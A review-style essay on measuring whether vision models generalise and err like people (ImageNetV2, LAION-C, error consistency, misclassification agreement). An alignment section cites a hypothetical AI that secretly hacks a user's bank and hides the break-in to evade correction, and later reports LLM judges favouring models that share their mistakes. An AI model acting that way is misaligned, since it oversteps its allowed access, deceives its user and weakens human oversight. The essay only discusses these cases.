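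Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by closely following the process that had produced ImageNet's original one. Models' accuracy was 11% to 14% lower on the new set. Recht and colleagues found evidence that this drop did not come from researchers gradually fitting their models to the old test pictures, which they had reused for almost a decade. Models that did better on the old pictures were ahead by an even larger margin on the new ones, whereas gains from such fitting should have shrunk.

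The drop could still have meant that the new pictures were harder for people too. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) therefore tested people on both sets. The five participants had all co-written the paper, because few others would have spent the time needed to learn a thousand categories.

Three of them first corrected the scoring. They reviewed 182,597 distinct answers that 72 models had given to 40,683 pictures, and marked each answer right or wrong. About 18% of the original pictures had more than one correct label. One picture was officially labelled "picket fence", but it also showed a groom and a gown in front of the fence. Under the new scoring, any correct label earned credit.

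All five people then practised on other pictures from the original set. They wrote a guide to the categories and consulted a judge of dog competitions about the breeds. For the test itself, Shankar and colleagues shuffled 1,000 original pictures together with 1,000 new ones. The participants labelled them over 28 days, taking a median of 26 seconds per picture, and could look up 100 example photographs of any category. These are the percentages they and three of the models got right:

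| | All pictures, original | All pictures, new | Objects only, original | Objects only, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
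| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

Person D and FixRes scored almost the same on the original pictures, at 95.7% and 95.5%, but D was 5.2 points ahead on the new ones. Each person's overall scores on the two sets differed by at most one point, while every model's score fell by between 5 and 8 points. FixRes fell by 5.9 points even though its training included a billion Instagram pictures.

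With 1,000 pictures in each set, chance alone could shift the difference between two scores by about 1.5 points for person E and 2.3 for FixRes. A small drop for people is still possible, but the drop for the models is too large to be due to chance. Memory doesn't explain the human result. Persons A, B and C had seen the test pictures at least six months earlier, during the label review, but D and E had not, and their accuracy was just as stable.

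The people and the models also found different pictures hard. All five people missed the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27, of which 19 showed objects. The two sets shared only two pictures, both with dogs in them. Shankar and colleagues recommend comparing models with human generalisation wherever human-like generalisation is the goal, which comes close to the criterion above. But their main result concerns equal accuracy, and a model could keep its accuracy on the new photographs while making errors that no person makes.

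More recent work suggests that the models' accuracy fell partly because of how they were scored. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that 23.85% of ImageNetV2 pictures have two valid labels and 24.03% have more than two. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the 11–14% drop to these pictures. They are more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original set, so accepting only one label per picture lowers a model's score more on ImageNetV2.

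This can't be the whole explanation for the 2020 gap, since Shankar and colleagues had already accepted every label they considered valid and still found a loss of 5 to 8 points. A more generous list of labels might reduce the loss further. Their figures also describe models from 2020 and earlier, so they don't estimate today's gap. Measuring that would require testing current models and newly trained people on both sets with the same labels.

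Tests on artificially altered pictures can't replace that comparison. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Models that performed well under artificial changes, such as added noise, often had little or no advantage under natural changes in the photographs. So a model that matches people on noisy pictures may not match them on new photographs.

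### A scale of human difficulty

Blur, contrast and noise are set in different units, so nobody can tell from the settings alone whether a given blur changes a picture more than a given loss of contrast. The usual definition of out-of-distribution doesn't help, because it refers to a model's training set and people have no such set. Xu and colleagues propose measuring how far a condition departs from the familiar one by how much it lowers human accuracy.

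They first convert each person's accuracy $a$ to a logit, $\ln(a/(1-a))$. Raw accuracies bunch up just below 100%, and the logit spreads them out. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the number of errors, for example, and the logit treats it as a much larger change than a fall from 52% to 50%. The score of a condition is then a statistic called Glass's delta:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

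Here $\bar{l}_d$ is the mean logit on the distorted pictures, $\bar{l}_{ud}$ is the mean logit on undistorted pictures, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation of the undistorted logits, which measures how much they vary. Suppose that people get 95% of ordinary photographs right and 80% of blurred ones, and that the standard deviation is 0.5. The logits are $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ and $\ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$, so the score is

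$$\Delta = \frac{1.39 - 2.94}{0.5} \approx -3.1$$

A score of zero means the alteration made no difference to people, and more negative scores mean it made recognition harder. In the data Xu and colleagues used, the undistorted logits had a mean of 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and a standard deviation of 0.28. A person guessing among 16 categories would score about −17 on this scale.

The undistorted mean and standard deviation are the same for every condition, so ranking conditions by their scores is the same as ranking them by people's average logit accuracy. The formula only adds a common zero and unit. The scale measures difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. People rarely see photographs of cars or dogs turned on their side, but rotating images by 90 degrees did not significantly lower accuracy, so by this measure the rotated images are hardly out-of-distribution for people.

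Xu and colleagues applied the score to 14 of the benchmark's 17 sets. Counting each strength of each alteration separately gave 65 distorted conditions. In seven of them, including sketches, very light blur and the sideways pictures, human accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy on undistorted pictures. Human accuracy was significantly above chance in 54 of the 65, so people may have been guessing in the other eleven.

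Xu and colleagues grouped the conditions by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the scores. Four curves scored best on two standard criteria that penalise each extra curve. They call the four groups reference, near, far and extreme. The reference group contains undistorted and barely altered pictures. People lose a moderate amount of accuracy in the near group, lose considerably more in the far group, and perform at chance in the extreme group. The far group is the least clear-cut, perhaps because few conditions fall in that range.

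Grouping conditions by difficulty puts together pictures that look nothing alike. Certain levels of blur, of a filter that keeps only fine edges, and of a distortion that jumbles local structure all reduce human accuracy by similar amounts. Xu and colleagues also compared which categories people confused with which, and found clearly more similar patterns within a difficulty group than between groups (an effect size of 0.60). Sharing the same kind of alteration mattered much less (0.16). A single average over all strengths of blur therefore mixes conditions in which people behave quite differently.

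The researchers then compared people with 31 models from three families. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, apply small filters across the picture. Vision transformers divide the picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Vision-language models, such as CLIP, learn from pictures paired with text. For each condition, Xu and colleagues calculated

$$\rho = \frac{\text{agreement between the model and people}}{\text{agreement between people}}$$

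where agreement combines two measures, one of whether observers fail on the same pictures and one of whether they then give the same wrong answer. If two people typically agree at 0.6 and a model agrees with people at 0.3, the ratio is 0.5. The researchers left out the extreme group, where people are only guessing.

In the near group, vision-language models and convolutional networks agreed with people significantly more than vision transformers did. In the far group, vision-language models and vision transformers agreed with people significantly more than convolutional networks did. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract, results and discussion support the order given here. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

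The near group shows again that a more accurate model is not always more human-like. Vision transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on easy pictures, but their errors on slightly harder ones were less like people's. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild alterations leave both shape and texture partly intact, so a convolutional network that relies on texture may still reach the same answers as a person who relies on shape. Severe alterations remove that overlap, and under strong blur and strong noise, the agreement between convolutional networks and people about which pictures are hard fell almost to zero.

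The evidence that the rankings changed is stronger than the evidence that differences in design explain the change. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers had trained on ImageNet, while the vision-language models had trained on other and usually much larger collections, and Xu and colleagues concede that training may account for some of the differences between families. They also count EfficientNet as a transformer, although its inventors presented it as a convolutional network. The reversal still matters for the criterion, because a researcher who had tested only mild alterations would have picked convolutional networks over transformers as the better match for people, and the results for the far group would have shown that choice to be wrong.

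### When models outdo people

A model can also differ from people by succeeding where they fail. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six image alterations that are unlikely to appear even in the huge collections of web pictures used to train some models. Blur and noise are no longer new to such models, because these collections contain many blurred and noisy photographs.

Three of the alterations break up the picture. One rebuilds it as a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures with matching colours, one shifts strips of it sideways, and one redraws it in bent vertical lines. The others cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with patches of other pictures ("stickers"), or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each alteration comes in five strengths, and the whole set has more than 130,000 pictures in 16 categories.

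Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the model-vs-human benchmark, so limited viewing time can explain much less of any human disadvantage. Li and colleagues compared the best person in each condition with the best model they tested. The two did about equally well on mosaics, shifted strips and vertical lines, and the best person beat every model at the strongest level of vertical lines. The best model did much better on stickers, geometric shapes and checkerboards.

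Choosing the best person in each condition probably overstates how well people perform. Each participant did 600 trials on average. If these were spread evenly over the 30 combinations of alteration and strength, each person saw only about 20 pictures per combination, and the highest of several scores based on 20 pictures is likely to include some luck. The models answered thousands of pictures per combination, so luck affected their scores much less.

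The altered pictures still contain most of the information needed to name the object. Li and colleagues trained one large model further on the six alterations, and its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. A model that succeeds on a picture where people fail may therefore be using cues that people don't use. Li and colleagues think the models very likely used the background.

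A model that names an object people can't make out departs from human-like behaviour, and how far it departs depends on which pictures the model itself gets wrong. Suppose people get 60 out of 100 stickered pictures right and a model gets 80 right. If the model's 20 errors are all on pictures that people also miss, there are only 20 pictures where one is right and the other is wrong. If its errors are all on pictures that people get right, there are 60. The model scores 20 points higher than people in both cases, but it differs from them on three times as many pictures in the second.

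Li and colleagues describe better performance on their benchmark as a sign of "super-human (in other words, less human-like)" vision. Higher accuracy alone shows only that models differ from people in how often they are right. As evidence that they also make different mistakes, Li and colleagues use error consistency between models and people, which ranged from 0 (chance level) to 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Earlier models had covered the same range on other pictures, and Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. The range alone is weak support for this, because it doesn't show whether the most accurate models are near the top or the bottom.

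Whether the models' success counts as a failure of likeness also depends on which sets people regard as similar. If similar sets are those on which people do equally well, heavily stickered pictures are a different task and the criterion doesn't apply. If people would say they are still just naming the object, which seems likely when part of it remains visible, the criterion applies and the models fail it. That failure matters in a model of human vision, but hardly matters in a tool such as a camera system, which is more useful if it can recognise objects despite stickers that confuse people.

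### Does safety require generalising like a person?

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have debated whether a safe system has to extend what it has learned to new cases as a person would. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a reply to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the premise that people can't put everything they know into words. A translator, for example, has knowledge that they can use only when they see a whole sentence. The reply argues that Christiano's approach, which divides a task into small pieces, would lose this kind of knowledge, including much of what people know about being helpful and keeping a user in control, and that the resulting system would take requests too literally.

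In one example from the discussion below the post, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know the user would object. One participant replied that this would be a failure of competence, which a capable system could probably avoid. On this view, the dangerous failures are those in which a system tries to escape correction, for instance by hiding the break-in because it expects the user to stop it.

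In another part of the exchange, one participant held that an AI needs human representations to generalise like a human. They thought that an AI doing sufficiently general and open-ended tasks would have to generalise this way to be safe, because otherwise a well-meant mistake could end in catastrophe. They also thought that narrow tasks, such as playing Go or proving theorems, don't require human-like generalisation, and that open-ended tasks don't either, to the extent that they can be split into narrow ones.

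The respondent agreed that AI systems will probably generalise differently from people, but drew the opposite conclusion, that safety should not depend on detailed claims about how a system will behave in new conditions. The respondent expected subtle, well-meant mistakes with catastrophic results to be rare. They thought the most likely ones were accidents such as starting a nuclear war, and that making an AI generalise like a person would not protect very well against those. The disagreement was therefore largely about how common such mistakes would be.

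In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith argues that an AI with strange motives could be safe if it reliably refused to act against human control in the situations it actually met. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes on adversarial images that people would not make, but may still be reliable enough for practical use, including on pictures unlike those in their training. A system that sorts cat pictures does not have to copy human judgement in every case, and people don't all agree with one another.

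The results on altered pictures support part of this analogy, since the best models in LAION-C named objects in very strange pictures without making the same errors as people. But a picture of a cat has a correct label whatever an observer says. When a user asks an AI to make some money, the acceptable ways of doing it depend largely on the user's judgement, so the system makes a mistake whenever it extends the request in a way the user would reject. Carlsmith answers that safety needs much less than a full match, because the system only has to recognise and reject the dangerous options.

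Carlsmith concedes that an AI with alien motives will be harder for people to predict in a new case. He also considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people, though he is more hopeful than some other researchers that it could work. His next essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, discusses one area where he thinks resemblance to people is important in its own right.

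## Agreement in errors

Testing whether a model matches people across similar situations requires a measure of how well two sets of answers match. High accuracy inflates the most obvious measure, the share of items on which two observers agree. Suppose a person and a network each get 90 of 100 photographs right. Even if they have no errors in common, they agree on the 80 photographs that both get right.

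Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to compare networks with people, and based it on Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic that researchers in psychology and medicine use to measure how well two raters agree. David Green had already argued in 1964 that a theory of perception should predict both a person's response on each trial and the average over many trials. He also expected accuracy to become a poor way of judging models once models improved.

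### Correcting for chance

The calculation starts from a record of which items each observer got right and wrong. The observed agreement, $p_{obs}$, is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement, $p_{exp}$, is the share on which they would agree if each observer's errors fell independently of the other's. For accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ it is

$$p_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

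Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

A kappa of 1 means that two observers are right and wrong on exactly the same items, 0 means that they agree as often as chance would predict, and a negative value means that they agree less often.

With both observers at 90%, the expected agreement is $0.9 \cdot 0.9 + 0.1 \cdot 0.1 = 0.82$. Kappa then depends on how many of their ten errors they share:

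| Shared errors | Photographs on which they agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 90 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 82 | 0 |
| 0 | 80 | −0.11 |

One shared error is expected by chance, since a network that misses a tenth of all photographs should miss about one of the ten that the person missed. Each further shared error adds 0.11 to the result, so a single photograph can change it considerably, which matters for experiments with few trials.

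The order in which people see the pictures can also distort kappa. People tire and make more mistakes towards the end of an experiment, so two people who see the same order may share errors for that reason alone. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order separately for each person.

### Why accuracy still matters

Kappa corrects for accuracy but still depends on it. Suppose the network gets all 100 photographs right and the person still misses ten. They agree on 90, and the expected agreement is also $0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0 = 0.9$, so kappa is 0. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa is 0 whenever one observer is perfect and the other is not. If both are perfect, the formula gives 0/0 and kappa is undefined.

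The proof shows that a perfect network has a kappa of zero with every imperfect person, even one who uses the same strategy and occasionally clicks on the wrong category. Zero error consistency therefore does not always imply different strategies, contrary to what Geirhos and colleagues state in their 2020 paper.

Unequal accuracies also put a cap on kappa. Observed agreement can be at most $1 - |p_1 - p_2|$, because the better observer must be right on some items that the other gets wrong. For a network at 98% and a person at 80%, the maximum is 0.82 and the expected agreement is 0.788, so

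$$\kappa_{max} = \frac{0.82 - 0.788}{1 - 0.788} \approx 0.15$$

The network reaches this value when both of its errors in 100 photographs are among the person's twenty, so its kappa looks low even though the person shares all its errors. The lowest possible value also depends on the two accuracies and is −0.04 here. Kappa can reach −1 only if each observer gets exactly half the items right and they are never right on the same item.

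Klein and colleagues give kappa a more intuitive meaning by imagining that one observer copies from the other. Say that the network copies the person's result on a share $c$ of the items, so that it is right where the person is right and wrong where the person is wrong. On the remaining items it answers independently, with the same accuracy as the person. The two agree on all the copied items and at chance level on the rest:

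$$p_{obs} = c + (1-c)\,p_{exp}$$

Putting this into the formula for kappa gives $\kappa = c$. A network that copied 44% of the person's results and made errors independently on the rest would therefore have an expected kappa of 0.44, the value for five shared errors.

If the accuracies differ, kappa is no longer equal to the copied share. For a person with accuracy $p$ and a network with accuracy $q$ that copies from the person, the result of Klein and colleagues becomes

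$$\kappa = c \cdot \frac{2p(1-p)}{p + q - 2pq}$$

For the person at 80% and the network at 98%, the fraction is about 1.5, and the maximum kappa of 0.15 corresponds to the network copying 10% of the person's results. The network can't copy more, because that 10% already contains two errors per hundred photographs in the full set, which is all the network makes. If the person copies from the network instead, the same kappa corresponds to copying 82%. Kappa alone therefore isn't enough to determine how much copying would produce it.

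The fraction equals 1 for every network if people get half of the items right. Klein and colleagues therefore advise choosing such items, so that kappa can be read directly as the copied share. Kappa is still capped, however. On these items, a network with 98% accuracy can't score above 0.04, because it makes far fewer errors than people do.

Their practical guidelines are less strict. They suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%. This matches normal practice in perception experiments, which aims to keep people motivated without letting them get nearly everything right. When people score 75% and the network scores 90%, kappa is a quarter larger than the copied share. This distortion is tolerable if the researcher reports both accuracies.

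### The experiments of 2020

Geirhos and colleagues first applied error consistency to ten people and sixteen standard networks trained on ImageNet. The people and networks classified 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes, and 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. When calculating accuracy on these mixed pictures, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it named the shape. They also used unaltered ImageNet photographs, for which they had answers from two people.

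People agreed with one another well beyond chance about which altered pictures were hard, and the networks agreed with one another even more. The highest kappa was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have different designs and very different numbers of layers. Kappa between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the mixed pictures.

One network in the comparison, CORnet-S, was supposed to resemble the brain. It has feedback connections, and its developers had called it the best current model of the brain areas that recognise objects. It led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well they predict the activity of neurons. These are the average kappas on the mixed pictures:

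| Observers | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| People and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| People and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| People and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S predicts neural activity well, but its errors agreed with people's no better than those of AlexNet, a model from 2012. Its highest agreement with any person was below the lowest agreement between two people. It made almost the same errors as ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections.

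Higher accuracy on ImageNet didn't reliably make networks more human-like either. On the line drawings and the mixed pictures, it made no difference to the kappa between networks and people. More accurate networks had a higher kappa with people on silhouettes and a lower one on ordinary photographs, although the photograph result depends on only two people.

The networks' low accuracy explains much of this. ResNet-50 named the shape in 18% of the mixed pictures, while the ten people did so in 62% to 86%. With accuracies this far apart, its average kappa with these people could not have exceeded about 0.12, so the measured 0.068 is more than half of the maximum. Even the two people whose accuracies differed most could have reached 0.42. On the line drawings, where ResNet-50 got 14% right and people averaged 87%, the maximum was about 0.05. Only the silhouettes allowed much agreement, with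 a maximum of about 0.55, and there the more accurate networks did make more human-like errors.

The near-zero kappas on the other two sets are thus mostly due to networks failing on pictures that people recognised easily. That is a large difference in behaviour, but accuracy already showed it. The comparison between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 doesn't have this weakness, because both had the same accuracy on the mixed pictures and so the same cap on their agreement with people. Feedback connections brought CORnet-S no closer to that cap than ResNet-50.

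### Larger training sets

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* extended the comparison to 52 networks and the 17 kinds of altered pictures in the model-vs-human benchmark. Some networks had trained on far more data than the 1.3 million photographs in the ImageNet contest. The researchers calculated kappa between a network and each person at every strength of every alteration, then averaged the values.

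On the sets of sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, mixed pictures and blurred pictures, people were more accurate than the networks overall, and a network's accuracy predicted almost perfectly how human-like its errors were. On the other twelve sets, networks were more accurate than people, but the more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors, and a large gap remained between the networks' errors and people's.

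Part of this contrast may be arithmetic. The maximum possible kappa is higher when a network's accuracy is closer to that of people, so improvement raises the maximum until the network matches human accuracy and lowers it after that. A network could therefore seem to become more human-like on the first five sets and stop doing so on the other twelve, even if the cues it uses don't change.

On sketches, CLIP and the SWSL networks, which had trained on up to 940 million images, scored higher and also made errors more like people's than like those of the standard networks. Across all 17 sets, CLIP had the highest kappa with people, though this was well below the kappa between two people.

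More training data was not enough by itself to make a network's errors agree with people's. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, had the highest accuracy on the altered pictures, clearly above people's, but its error consistency with people was poor. One difference from CLIP is that another network generated many of Noisy Student's training labels, while CLIP learned from text that accompanied its images on the web.

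To find out what made CLIP special, the researchers replaced ImageNet's labels with CLIP's own answers and trained a ResNet-50 on them. It was no more accurate on altered pictures than an ordinary ResNet-50. Another ResNet-50, trained with CLIP's method of matching pictures to text, had very low accuracy on altered pictures. They concluded that CLIP's design and training method work in combination. Both tests measured accuracy, so they do not explain why CLIP's errors were more like people's.

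The networks may agree with one another for a simpler reason: whatever their design, networks trained on the same pictures can learn the same shortcuts, such as the link between cows and grass. If so, two networks of the same design trained on very different pictures should agree less than two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures. The 2021 paper reports evidence for this prediction. Agreement among many networks is therefore weak evidence that their shared answer is human-like, because they may all have learned it from the same pictures.

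### How certain are the values?

The measurements that both papers use to compare networks are not very precise. Klein and colleagues show how to calculate a confidence interval for kappa by *bootstrapping*. If an experiment has 160 trials, a computer draws 160 trials from them at random, so some occur several times and others not at all, and recalculates kappa. After many repetitions, the confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

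The intervals for kappa are wide. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5 and 400 trials, the interval spanned about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in the 2021 benchmark. Each condition in that benchmark has only 160 to 640 pictures. Small samples also bias the estimate when accuracy is very high or very low. A random sample may contain no errors by one of the observers, which makes kappa zero and pulls the average down.

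Klein and colleagues then repeated the benchmark's whole calculation on resampled data. People still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with people, so chance in the selection of trials does not explain the gap. Differences between networks were much less certain. When the researchers ranked all 52 networks by kappa, every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours.

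To test how stable the ranking was, the paper compared the original order with the order in each resampled data set. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, averaged 0.88. Tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 94% of pairs kept their order and 6% swapped. (The paper gives 88% instead of 94%, but 88% is tau itself.) A network near the top is therefore probably more human-like by this measure than one near the bottom, but the difference between fifth and sixth place means little.

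Brain-Score uses the same human data, and its ranking has the same problem. Klein and colleagues could not access the networks' individual answers, so they used the copying model to estimate the intervals. A version of CLIP was again clearly first, but any of the other networks in the top ten could have been second.

Confidence intervals account only for chance variation in the data. Klein and colleagues also point out that people's accuracies in the benchmark are closer to one another than to the networks', so one would expect higher kappas between people from the caps alone. The measured kappas do differ, but some of the gap reflects how often networks are right rather than where they go wrong. In 2026, Xu and colleagues analysed easier and harder conditions separately and still found the gap for almost all models, but they used the same human answers, so this is not an independent replication.

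### Giving the same wrong answer

Error consistency does not measure which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person mistakes a bear for a cat and a network mistakes the same bear for a book, kappa counts this as agreement because both are wrong. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare this to a multiple-choice exam. When two students get the same question wrong, a teacher learns more from seeing that they chose the same wrong option, which suggests a shared misunderstanding or an ambiguous question.

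Their measure, *misclassification agreement*, uses only the items that both observers get wrong. It applies Cohen's kappa to the labels they gave:

$$\text{MA} = \frac{\tilde p_o - \tilde p_e}{1 - \tilde p_e}, \qquad \tilde p_e = \sum_i a_i b_i$$

Here $\tilde p_o$ is the share of joint errors on which the two observers gave the same label, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the shares on which each observer gave label $i$. Suppose the person and the network both miss the same ten photographs of bears. Each answers "cat" five times and "dog" five times, and they give the same answer on eight photographs. By chance they would agree on $0.5 \cdot 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5$ of the ten, so misclassification agreement is $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.6$. If the network answered "dog" wherever the person answered "cat", and vice versa, misclassification agreement would be −1. Error consistency on the full hundred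 would be 1 in both cases.

On the model-vs-human data, many pairs of observers scored high on one measure and low on the other. Pairs with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement came mostly from heavily altered images, where both observers were often wrong. The opposite pattern was common where accuracy was high, and there misclassification agreement is calculated from very few images. Two observers who are each 90% accurate and make independent errors are both wrong on about one image in a hundred, which is far too few to measure their agreement.

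By both measures, pairs of networks matched best, pairs of people typically came second, and pairs of one person and one network matched worst. The separation was less clear for misclassification agreement. On photographs restyled as paintings, two people gave the same wrong answer less consistently than most pairs of networks did. Guessing probably contributes, because people can recognise almost nothing in some altered pictures, and two people who are guessing have no reason to choose the same label.

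The 2026 paper shows why both measures are useful. At 5% contrast, people agreed unusually well about which pictures they could name, but their wrong answers had little in common. A faint picture seems to be either visible enough to recognise or not, and people who can't see it just guess. Under strong blur, people still gave similar wrong answers, which may be because the object's rough outline suggests the same wrong object to several people. The models shared fewer of these mistakes, and among the three alterations that the paper plots in detail, blur produced the largest gap between people and models in misclassification agreement. A model would have to make particular mistakes to be human-like on blurred pictures, but there is often no typical human mistake on very faint ones.

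In the 2024 paper, Xu and colleagues also tested whether similar errors go with similar internal responses. They compared pairs of networks, whose internal responses are available, and found that the behavioural and internal measures generally rose and fell together on a given set of pictures. Inception differed from other convolutional networks on both misclassification agreement and the internal measures, but error consistency was less sensitive to the difference. Shared wrong answers are therefore useful evidence about the inside of a network. They are weaker evidence of internal similarity between people and networks, because the study did not measure people's internal responses, and two networks are built far more alike than a network and a brain.

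### Confusing the same categories

Misclassification agreement requires both observers to have seen the same pictures. *Class-level error divergence* compares which categories the observers confuse and requires only a table of each observer's errors. Researchers can apply it to old experiments that published these tables but not the individual answers. They can also compare the categories people confuse in blurred pictures with those they confuse in noisy ones, as Xu and colleagues did when they grouped alterations by difficulty.

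For each true category $i$, the researcher works out what share of an observer's errors went to each wrong label. Adding half an error to every count prevents a confusion that never occurred in a small sample from counting as impossible. The difference between two observers' shares, $\pi_i^A$ and $\pi_i^B$, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of each from the midpoint between them. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no label in common. The overall score is a weighted sum over the categories:

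$$\text{CLED} = \sum_i w_i \, \text{JSD}(\pi_i^A, \pi_i^B)$$

Suppose a person who misclassifies a cat answers "dog" 80% of the time and "bear" 20%, and a network does the reverse. The midpoint is 50–50, and the divergence for cats is about 0.28, ignoring the added half errors. If cats account for half of all errors and the two observers' other confusions are identical, the overall score is 0.14. The 2026 paper weights each category this way, by its share of the errors. The 2024 paper weighted by the number of errors, so the divergence could grow just because there were more errors, and scores from the two papers are not comparable.

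A low divergence is much weaker evidence of agreement than shared errors on individual pictures. If a person mistakes five of ten cat photographs for dogs, and a network mistakes the other five for dogs, their confusions are identical and the divergence is 0. But exactly one of them is right on each photograph, so kappa is −1. A network can learn that cats look more like dogs than like cars without having trouble with the same cat pictures as people do.

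Combining several people's answers can hide differences in a similar way. In 2018, Rajalingham and colleagues compared the object recognition of humans, monkeys and networks image by image. Geirhos and colleagues note that this analysis combined the participants' answers before comparing them with the networks'. The combined answers show which images are hard for people in general, but not whether a network's errors match one person's about as well as another person's would. CORnet-S did well on the 2018 analysis, which gave its developers behavioural evidence that it resembled primates. It did poorly on error consistency, so this evidence did not extend to individual people's errors.

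### A version for language models

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Error consistency ignores both these probabilities and which wrong answer the model chose. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the measure that uses both, called *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement*.

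Observed agreement becomes the probability that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities:

$$p_{obs} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\, p_2(o \mid x)$$

where $x$ runs over the $N$ questions and $o$ over the options for each question. The expected agreement uses $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. It assumes that independent models spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. With $k$ options per question,

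$$p_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

The final step is the same as for kappa. If two models answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, are always certain, and miss the same questions, their error consistency is 1. Their expected agreement in the new measure is $0.64 + 0.04/3 \approx 0.653$. If they always choose the same wrong option, the new measure is also 1. If they never choose the same wrong option, observed agreement is 0.8 and the new measure is $(0.8-0.653)/(1-0.653) \approx 0.42$. When a question has two options, only one is wrong, so the new measure equals error consistency for models that are always certain.

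The probabilities matter most when a model gives its top options similar probabilities. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the models disagree completely when only their top choices are counted, even though their probabilities are almost identical. Their agreement is 0.50 when the probabilities are included.

Goel and colleagues used the measure to compare models with each other. They had nine language models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. One judge marked 71% of the answers correct for a smaller model from its own family and 67% for a model from another family, although the smaller model scored 41% on the multiple-choice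 version of the questions and the other scored 51%. The researchers also report that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. Agreement among capable models can therefore come from shared mistakes, as it can among image classifiers, and a panel of such models is a poor substitute for human answers.

In principle, the same formula could compare a model with people, using the share of people who choose each option in place of a second model's probabilities. But it gives no credit for shared uncertainty. Two identical models that are split 50–50 on every two-option question have observed and expected agreement of 0.5, so they score 0. Ma and Peters want a model to reproduce how often people give each answer, and by that standard the two models match perfectly. The new measure therefore suits questions on which observers mostly settle on one answer. For items that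 divide people, a direct comparison of the two sets of probabilities, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is closer to what human-like behaviour means.

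## Human disagreement as the standard

When people give different answers to an item, a researcher has to decide whether a model should match one person, the majority, or the spread of answers across a population.

### One person, the majority or the spread

In 2015, some people who saw a photograph of a dress online saw blue with black lace, others saw white with gold lace, and many were certain they were right. Suppose 60 out of 100 people see blue and 40 see white. A model of one person who sees white should always answer "white", a model of the majority should always answer "blue", and a model of the population should answer "blue" 60% of the time.

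| Model's answer | Chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person | Kullback-Leibler divergence from people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always "white" | 40% | Infinite |
| Always "blue" | 60% | Infinite |
| "Blue" 60% of the time | 52% | 0 |

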